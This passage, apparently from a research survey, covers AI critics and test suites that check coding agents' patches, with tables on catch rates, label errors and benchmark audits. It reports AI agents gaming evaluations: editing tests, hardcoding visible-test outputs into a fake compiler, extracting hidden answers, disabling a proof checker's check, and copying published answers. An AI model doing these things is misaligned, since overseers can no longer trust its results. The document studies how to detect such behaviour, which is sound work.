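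Neither kind of copy shows how the solver reached its result. In a case from *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration* (2026), a different system despite the name, an agent's answer about a park read well, but a map recorded 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one it chose. Similarly, rerunning a coding agent's final code would not reveal that it had looked up the official fix or temporarily edited a test. The critic can test parts of the record by replaying them. If a recorded run changes its environment, *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system for producing training data, accepts the run only if a replay reaches the same end state. Replaying works less well for commands that depended on the network or the time of day.

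### CriticGPT, which could only read

OpenAI's CriticGPT could not run the code it reviewed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it from a GPT-4 model to read a programming question and an answer, and to comment on passages it quoted from the answer. The answers were short and were not part of a repository.

To get training data, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique mentioned it. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

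Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. Those reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could also run the code, which the models could not. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar libraries and hard bugs. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

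In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT made one valid criticism and one unnecessary one. A function was supposed to open files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and it checked whether the path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would pass. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

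CriticGPT and ChatGPT both nitpicked and invented bugs much more often than humans did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT fell between the models and humans working alone. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 critiques for each answer and picking the one with the highest total of predicted rating plus a bonus for each highlighted passage. With a bigger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones.

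The finding that critics failed to help people judge competitive programming comes from an appendix to the same paper. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly change their accuracy.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the effort was mismatched, because they had to sample many solutions to get one that passed, while an early version of the critic got only one attempt at each critique. Neither the critic nor the contractors could run code in any version of the experiment, so the experiment can't show whether running it would have helped. Running a small case is an obvious thing to try, since contest programs read an input and print an answer.

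### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole repository and run code. OpenAI trained it as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max coding models. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse.)

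The researchers compared reviewers on recent changes to popular open-source projects and had people assess the comments. With only the diff, the list of changed lines, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it also had the repository and could run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved the results further. The researchers report the two kinds of access together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over the diff-only reviewer came from running code rather than reading more of it.

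The human assessments are themselves unreliable. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. More than once, she had dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

A second experiment varied how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the reviewer could use. The researchers measured recall, the share of known bugs the reviewer reported, on issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the solver had used. Additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code written by Codex, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the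 token limit shrank. Because an earlier reviewer had found every bug in the test set, the experiment gives little evidence about bugs that this line of models tends to miss.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests differ. The comments on Codex's code may have been wrong more often, or people who delegate a change to an agent may put less work into answering comments on it. A code change is also weak evidence that the comment was right, because an author, often with Codex's help, may simply do what the comment asks.

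### What a comment is worth

OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the cost the developer avoids if the comment is right, C_human verification is the cost of checking it, and C_false alarm is the extra damage if it is wrong, such as lost trust.

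Suppose the critic has read the Django patch and suspects that 1 gets through, but has not run any commands. In this example with invented numbers, the suspicion has a 0.3 chance of being right. A real bug would take up 100 minutes of the developer's time later, checking the comment takes 30, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 30 − 0.7 × 20 = −14 minutes, so the critic should not make it.

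Now suppose the critic runs the command first and includes it in the comment. The chance of being right rises to 0.95, and checking takes 2 minutes. The value becomes 0.95 × 100 − 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 92 minutes.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

The threshold is 42% (50/120) if checking takes 30 minutes and 18% (22/120) if it takes 2 minutes. A command that the developer can repeat would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the critic more certain.

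The formula leaves out the cost of running the critic. It also assigns no penalty when the critic misses a bug. That is reasonable for a tool that offers suggestions, but less so in the full protocol, where a judge may take the critic's silence as a reason to accept the patch. Trębacz and colleagues warn of this kind of over-reliance, in which teams treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Catch rates and costs with full access

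All 90 patches that Shen and colleagues used had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests, but stronger tests and later inspection marked 55 of them as wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three "effort" settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table counts the few unreadable verdicts as rejections.

| Reviewer | Effort | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Mean cost per review |
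|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 0.33 | 0.06 | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.53 | 0.06 | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 0.55 | 0.06 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 0.35 | 0.06 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 0.40 | 0.09 | $0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 0.51 | 0.09 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 0.22 | 0.06 | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 0.36 | 0.20 | $0.004 |
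| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.11 | $0.008 |

These reviewers rejected wrong patches far more often than correct ones, whereas the reviewers that read organised summaries in Guo and colleagues' study mostly did not. If a solver submitted 100 patches of this kind and 10 were flawed, Opus at medium effort would reject about 5 of the flawed ones and 5 of the correct ones. About half its rejections would be justified, compared with 11% for the cascade in the same calculation. The two studies used different models and patches, so the difference can't be attributed to command access alone. Even at the best setting, the reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

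At low effort, Opus skipped its thinking stage in 18 of 90 reviews and accepted all 18 patches, 6 of which were wrong. Medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches than low effort, at an extra cost of about $0.41 each. High effort caught one more than medium, for an extra $2.30.

The labels are seriously in doubt, though, and some of the acceptances counted as misses may have been correct. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers in the study, later judged that the original issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, and did not require it for 32. Without those 32, all three models still did better at high effort than at low, but no difference passed the study's statistical threshold.

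Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking takes less work than solving because a solver has to search widely for a change that works, while a critic needs to find only one case where it fails. This is true of a flawed patch, but a correct patch has no failing case, so the critic has to decide when to stop looking. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) ran a commercial Codex reviewer on security reviews. Each run made 12 to 47 tool calls and took from about one to ten minutes. On two of seven test cases, a second run reversed the first run's verdict.

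Extra checking also doesn't always help. You et al. compared published judges on three standard benchmarks, and most of the judges that gathered evidence did worse than good ones that only reasoned. In those benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two written responses, and running commands usually reveals little about them. The result is weaker evidence about patches, because running code can answer questions that reading it leaves unanswered.

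### Blind spots that the critic and solver share

OpenAI's reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model. Trębacz raised the concern that such a model might by default write code that gets past its own reviewer, without intending to deceive.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) states that two reviewers reduce errors only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose a solver misreads 20% of requirements and a critic, working alone, would also misread 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both misread the same requirement only 4% of the time. If they misread the same requirements, that figure is 20%, and the critic catches none of the solver's misreadings.

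Choosing a critic from another company may help, but there is little evidence for this. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Opus review the same code changes with the same prompt, and each found problems that the other missed. The paper warns against attributing this to the difference between companies, because it was observed only once. In an earlier part of the study, two runs of one design scored 15 and 20 out of 24, so chance could produce a large difference. Different systems can also make the same mistake. The agent that wrote the faulty year-formatting patch apparently mistook `format` for Python's built-in function, as did Claude Opus 4.5 when it reviewed the patch without the template.

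*We Fixed the Scorer First* also quotes a more suggestive result from another 2026 study. Different models that voted after reading the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. If something similar holds for code, running a command would matter more than bringing in a second company's model, because the command's output doesn't depend on what the critic believes about `format`. But the critic still chooses which command to run based on what it believes about the task, so running commands is much better at correcting wrong ideas about what the code does than wrong ideas about what the user wanted.

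Relying on memory may be another common weakness. Shen and colleagues found that Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the issue text alone, presumably because it had seen the fix in training. Models used to label the 270 Opus reviews marked memory of the fix as decisive in 107 of them. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the others. Harder patches might explain the difference, but a critic that recognises a familiar solution could well stop checking too soon.

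### Code that is easier to check

Developers can also change the code so that a weak critic has less to work out. Winninger (2026) tested this in *Steerability via constraints* with Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model, and a Python program of about 500 lines with 11 hidden backdoors. The program had two versions that behaved the same. The strict version used automatic checkers, data that could not change after creation and precise type declarations, and kept the program's rules next to the code they governed. The ordinary version used looser declarations and kept the rules in a separate architecture file.

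In half the conditions the reviewer also had a documentation tool of about 200 lines. It printed a function's description or a module's rules on request, without running the program. The reviewer looked at one function at a time and made several passes, each to answer one question, such as whether the function's behavior matched its name and description.

| Code | Documentation tool | Backdoors caught | Recall | Precision |
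|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| Strict | No | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Strict | Yes | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

Precision here is the share of the reviewer's warnings that were right. It dropped when the reviewer had strict code but no tool, perhaps because the reviewer could see more rules but had no efficient way to check them.

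Three of the four extra backdoors caught in the last row compared with the first broke a rule of the whole program, and the reviewer of the ordinary code without the tool missed all three. Much of the gain may therefore come from where the rules were written down, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the stricter types and checkers. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and the results depended heavily on how the reviewer worked. With an earlier prompt that covered everything in a single pass, the reviewer caught 5 of 8 backdoors in the ordinary code without the tool and 4 of 8 in the strict code with the tool.

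## How partial and full test suites expose flawed solutions

In this protocol, the solver and the critic run some of the tests to find out how the patch behaves, and researchers later use the full suite to grade the critic's verdict. Using the same tests for both purposes is a problem, because a critic that can run half of the full suite will get many verdicts right just by copying the results.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examine the evidence that 33 studies and audits gave for claiming that patches were correct. They distinguish tests that influenced the choice of patch from tests that researchers withheld until the choice was final. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite. A plausible patch may still be incorrect, because any suite covers only some of the ways people will use the program.

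### Who sees which tests

Designers can decide separately what the solver, the critic and the judge may see. Each arrangement measures something different:

| Who sees what | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| Solver and critic see the partial suite, and nobody sees the rest | Whether the critic finds faults that the solver's own testing missed |
| Only the critic sees the partial suite | The combined value of a critic and some extra tests |
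| The judge sees the partial suite's results but no critique | How far the tests get without a critic |
| The critic or judge sees the full suite's results | Whether it can read a decisive result correctly |
| The solver sees the full suite | Very little, because no independent answer key remains |

The protocol uses the first arrangement, and the third is a useful comparison. Guo and colleagues used the fourth when they gave reviewers the official results.

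In SWE-bench, the solver gets the issue and the repository from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its solution (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The solver can still run any older tests in the repository as its partial suite.

A solver that can submit repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed will use those results to guide its next attempt, even when the text of the tests is hidden. Wu and colleagues therefore count a final check as separate only if the solver had access to neither the tests nor their outcomes.

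The solver's code must also have no role in grading. Wu and colleagues describe an old setup for repairing the interpreter of the programming language PHP, in which the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) copy the hidden tests into a fresh container only after the solver has finished, and replace any test folder the solver left behind.

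### What a change from failing to passing shows

A bug in Checkmk, a program that monitors computer networks, shows how fail-to-pass tests (which cover the reported problem) differ from pass-to-pass tests (which cover existing behaviour). When Checkmk had no record of a network link's state, it stored the value `None` and used traffic counters to decide whether to report the link as up or unknown. A programmer tidying the code replaced `None` with an empty list. A later check treated anything other than `None` as real information, so Checkmk began reporting such links as down. Of the five tests taken from the eventual fix, four pass on both the faulty and fixed versions. Only the fifth is evidence of the bug, because it fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one.

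In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 172 review problems from bugs like this one. The reviewing agent sees the change that introduced the bug, but not the tests or the later fix. It has to say whether there is a bug and which lines caused it. All 172 changes contain a bug, so measuring how often the agent rejects correct changes would require a separate set.

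Shi and colleagues started with 522 candidates. To rule out failures caused by the environment, they reran the tests in fresh containers and had a model check whether the change explained each failure.

A fail-to-pass result proves only that the test distinguishes the old code from the official fix. The test may not distinguish a good fix from a bad one, so *SWEPatchTest (2026)* grades a test suite on whether it separates correct from incorrect patches for the same issue.

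### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a full suite has N tests and a flawed patch fails k of them. Someone picks n tests at random to form the partial suite. The flaw escapes if all k failing tests are among those left out. There are C(N, n) ways to pick n tests, where C(N, n) is the number of different groups of n that N items can form, and C(N − k, n) of those groups avoid every failing test. The chance of a miss is therefore

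P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

With 40 tests, 2 of which fail, a partial suite of 10 leaves out 30. The chance that it leaves out one failing test is 30/40, and the chance that it then leaves out the other is 29/39. Multiplying them gives 56%. The same calculation gives the other entries for a 40-test suite:

| Tests the patch fails | Miss with 10 visible tests | Miss with 20 | Miss with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
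| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% | 0.04% |

This also gives a baseline for the critic. If 10 random tests catch 44% of these flawed patches on their own, a critic that runs those tests and catches 50% has added only 6 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the visible tests are a random sample. Real partial suites often consist of tests that are quick to run, and these can miss whole classes of faults. La and colleagues had eleven combinations of model and coding tool write missing features for games built on Unreal Engine. Of the 493 submissions that passed all the quicker tests, 209 (42%) failed at least one end-to-end test, which runs a full game session. On tasks whose suites also had mid-level tests of several parts working together, the failure rate was 26%.

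When a game character loses health, for example, a small test can check the damage calculation, but checking that another player's machine receives the new value requires a networked game. One task had ten tests, and five of the eleven submissions failed only the test that plays a two-round match over a network. A partial suite without that test would always miss the fault, while nine tests chosen at random would miss it 10% of the time.

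The formula also assumes that the solver finished the patch before anyone chose the tests. If the solver revises its code until it passes the visible tests, those tests don't catch any flaw that remains. In an extreme case, a solver that can see 10 of 40 tests writes a program that stores those 10 answers and fails the other 30. That program always passes the 10 visible tests, but it would pass 10 tests drawn at random from the 40 only about once in 850 million draws.

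Rerunning the visible tests then doesn't help the critic tell good patches from bad ones, so it has to find the flaw another way.

### What SpecBench measures

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of code written to pass them. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification, starter code and, on average, about 60 visible tests, while about 90 more stay hidden.

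The visible tests mostly cover one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test might use all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both suites.

Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

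Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test is the share of hidden tests passed. They ran about 2,000 attempts with Codex (using GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (using Opus 4.6) and OpenCode, an open-source tool they paired with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code. Some versions of that program kept whichever candidate had the best visible score.

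Average visible scores were close to the maximum for all the models, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was about 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score under all three search methods. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had one. The results don't cover models released since then.

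The gap was also larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Most of the short tasks are in Python and nearly all the long ones are in C, so some of the effect may come from the language or the kind of program.

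More searching did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse, as in the team's earlier study of code for graphics chips. Giving the agent harder visible tests, which included combinations of features, had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

Four programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

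| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| An earlier, real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| A database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

In one case, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program it recognised and printed the stored output. The search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it selected the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. A critic could spot this cheat by reading the code or by compiling one new program.

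The agent had written a separate piece of code for each of the database's features, and the pieces couldn't share what they needed for a combined query. Zhao and colleagues found that unintended failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits.

Claude's C Compiler was built by Opus 4.6 under human supervision, outside SpecBench. Its developers had checked it against a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. Nearly all its failures in SpecBench were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that used `break` outside a loop, and the standard suite doesn't test for this. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that suite, so they weren't really held out for this compiler. Without them, its score on the hidden tests would be about 66%.

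The name "reward hacking gap" is misleading. The gap measures how much the visible score overstates performance on the hidden tests, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from misunderstanding the task or finding the combinations too hard. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Hidden tests also may not be the best way to identify cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a benchmark on which model judges identified it better.

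### When the answer key is too weak

A full suite can also miss faults. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches from the top 30 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the official tests, but when the researchers strengthened those tests, 2,184 patches (about 20%) failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Yu and colleagues first had a model write tests for relevant lines of code that the official suite never ran. They then had it write faulty versions of the official fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. They also tried to remove tests that would reject a different but correct solution.

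One task required changing how Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database tool. The official fix converts the password to text first, but the official tests use only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. The strengthened suite includes a numeric password, and those patches fail it.

It's debatable whether those 25 patches were wrong, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. The same doubt applies to the labels in Shen and colleagues' study. The 20% figure may therefore include some correct patches.

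*Probe to Generate (2026)* gives a clearer example of weak tests in another Django task. The official tests check the function that makes text safe to display on a web page, but not the code that uses its output to turn web addresses into links. The researchers changed the official fix so that this later step behaved differently, and the changed version still passed every test.

### When the answer key rejects correct work

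Tests can also reject a correct solution because they require a detail that the solver could not have known. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the task description did not specify. One SymPy task described only one of the three bugs that the original programmer had fixed, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

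The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard, but it means that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, had serious problems. An audit that starts from failures is also unlikely to find weak tests, because weak tests let bad patches pass.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one task, its written reasoning included a parameter that a later version of Django had introduced. A pass on such a task may come from a memorized fix rather than from working out the solution.

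OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro after recommending that developers switch to it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, found that 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken according to a review by agents and a researcher, and 34.1% according to human engineers. Both reviews looked only at the 286 tasks that an automated filter had selected. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agent review in 4.1%.

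In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to find overly strict tests automatically. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks.

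One flagged task was to make pylint, a code-checking tool, store its data in a standard location. The issue named the folder, but the official test required a different one, and none of the top 30 systems passed.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the strict tests and then reran 2,186 failed patches from those 30 systems. The patches had failed only tests of the new behaviour, and 61% now passed.

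But loosening any test lets more patches through, whether or not they are correct. The new pylint test, for instance, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. Claude left all the tests that neither model had flagged alone when it could decline to change them, but when Aggarwal and Hu forced it to loosen them, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. They therefore treat the 61% as an upper bound.

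### How wrong labels change the critic's score

A critic that correctly approves a patch will lose points if the answer key wrongly labels that patch as flawed. Suppose a share a of the patches labelled flawed are actually correct, and a share b of those labelled correct are actually flawed. Let c be the critic's true catch rate and o its true over-rejection rate. If the critic treats mislabelled patches like any others of the same true quality, researchers will measure

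measured catch rate = (1 − a)c + ao

measured over-rejection rate = (1 − b)o + bc

The two measured rates differ by (1 − a − b)(c − o), so wrong labels make the critic look worse at telling good patches from bad ones.

The audits give a rough idea of how large a and b could be. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that b could be about 0.20. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 1,331 failed patches passed the looser tests, which is about 35% of all the failures by the 30 systems. Both figures are probably too high, so the table also shows a milder case:

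| Critic | True catch / over-rejection | Measured if a = 0.15, b = 0.10 | Measured if a = 0.35, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.65 / 0.20 |
| Good | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.26 |
| Weak | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.28 |

With the larger errors, even a perfect critic appears to miss 35% of flawed patches. Researchers can correct the score only if they know how many labels are wrong. Measured rates of 0.62 and 0.26 could come from a critic with true rates of 0.90 and 0.10 if the label errors are large, or about 0.69 and 0.21 if they are mild.

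Better solvers may make the problem worse, because they leave fewer real faults but still fail tests that demand an unstated detail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 systems solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems solved. A critic's measured catch rate could therefore fall as solvers improve, even if the critic stays the same.

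Wrong labels can also raise a critic's score. A critic that has memorized the official fix may reject a correct patch that puts pylint's data in the folder the issue asked for, and this will count as a catch because the patch is labeled wrong. A critic can also get undeserved credit for approving a flawed patch that passes the tests. The formulas don't cover these cases, because the critic's errors match the errors in the labels.

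Researchers can review the labels by hand, but they shouldn't check only the cases where the critic disagrees with the answer key. Every correction would then raise the critic's score, and any errors the critic and the key share would remain. La and colleagues instead picked 39 tasks at random and had two experts review 195 submissions to them, regardless of whether the submissions had passed. The experts upheld every verdict, but the team had already revised its tests and instructions in response to failures in earlier runs.

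## How well tests and critics detect reward hacking

A patch can pass the full test suite because the solver cheated, so evaluators have to notice the cheating and decide how to score it. Both steps mattered a great deal when METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the news outlet Transformer. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same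 agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The lowest estimate also depends on how well METR detects cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success.

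### Mistakes, shortcuts and gaming

As the SpecBench results showed, a high visible score for poor work can come from honest failure as well as from cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, shows how similar the two can look. In his example, an agent has to match six customer orders to delivery records. Its visible score is the share of the orders on its list that it has marked complete. Here are three ways it could get a perfect score with half the work done correctly:

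- It records all six orders, makes mistakes in three of them, and marks all six complete.
- It records three orders and marks all six complete.
- It records three orders and removes the other three from the list.

The agent fails honestly in the first run and manipulates the score in the other two. To tell these cases apart, Kezendirane undoes the suspected manipulation and recalculates the score. When he puts the missing orders back on the list or clears the unsupported marks, the score falls to 50%. The first run has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 100%.

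The same method would work on software. If a solver edited a test file, a critic can restore the original and rerun the tests to see whether the edit raised the score. The rerun doesn't show whether the solver intended to cheat, and Kezendirane says his labels cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

Heuristic solutions fall between mistakes and gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses the term for a program that handles many of the given tests without solving the general problem, such as one that computes the answer properly for small inputs and always prints 0 for large ones. The paper calls this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it may be the solver's best effort. The solver is at least being honest if its explanation admits the limitation.

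### Where each form shows

| What the solver does | In the patch | In the console record | In held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes special cases for visible tests | Usually visible | The solver reads the tests, then writes the cases | Usually fail, but may pass if the rest of the program works |
| Alters the tests or the program that runs them | Visible if the patch includes those files | Visible, even if the solver later undoes the change | Reveal nothing if the solution itself is correct |
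| Imitates the expected output | Usually visible as stored answers | The solver stops work on the real program | Usually fail on new inputs |
| Obtains hidden answers | May look like honest work | The search or download is visible | Pass |
| Adjusts its program until the visible score rises | May look like honest work | Repeated scoring is visible | Score drops |
| Uses a heuristic | Visible to a reader who understands the problem | The solver may give up on a full solution | May pass if they have the same gaps as the visible tests |

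Giving the critic the console record is most clearly useful when an agent may have copied the answers. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. One agent built a program that did this from the supplied data. Another found the correct answers in a public repository and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, and an output file doesn't show how the agent produced it.

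In another of their examples, the evidence was in the submitted files. An agent that had to prove a theorem included a setting in its submission that turned off one of the proof checker's checks. The checker accepted the false proof even though it ran in a separate environment that the agent could not alter.

The console record also shows only what the agent did and saw, not what the testing system did, such as which files it collected or where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues built a corpus of 456 human-labelled runs and tested whether detectors could tell runs that exploited a weakness from runs that only had one available. A detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate, compared with 96% for BenchShield, which also uses records from the testing system. A critic that sees only the solver's console record is closer to the transcript-only detector, so designers should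 consider giving the critic the testing system's records too.

### EvilGenie's three detectors

Gabor and colleagues gave an agent 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each problem came in a folder with a template for the solution, the tests and the program that runs them. The agent had ten minutes per problem and could edit any file in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

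They compared three detectors:

1. The held-out tests flag a solution that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test.
2. The edit detector flags any change to the test files, including deletion.
3. A model judge reads the problem and the final solution, and decides whether the solution is reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. It sees neither the tests nor the console record.

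Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Their tests accepted only one of several valid answers, or contained cases that broke the problem's own rules. Converted from the published percentages, the counts for three commercial agents were:

| Agent | Reward hacking, 145 clear problems | Heuristics, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
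| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agents often hacked outright when the tests were unfair but rarely did when they were fair. Overly strict tests, which the audits of SWE-bench found in large numbers, may therefore encourage cheating as well as fail correct work. These results come from 2025 agents. When the researchers ran more models in a shared setup, Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones, but the researchers found no significant trend across all developers.

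The held-out tests flagged only 4 of Claude Code's 33 hacks and heuristics on the clear problems. Another 26 failed some of the visible tests, so the rule, which covers only solutions that pass all of them, didn't apply, but an ordinary test suite would have rejected these anyway. The remaining three were heuristics that passed every test, which is more worrying. They passed because the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones.

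Failing a held-out test is also weak evidence of cheating. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

The edit detector has the opposite problem, because it detects changes but not the reasons for them. Gemini deleted the test program in five cases, always after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In another case it removed the time limit from the test program. Gabor and colleagues count this edit as reward hacking, although the solution was correct and also passed with the original program.

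The model judges did better. The researchers tested seven of them on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which included 12 examples of reward hacking:
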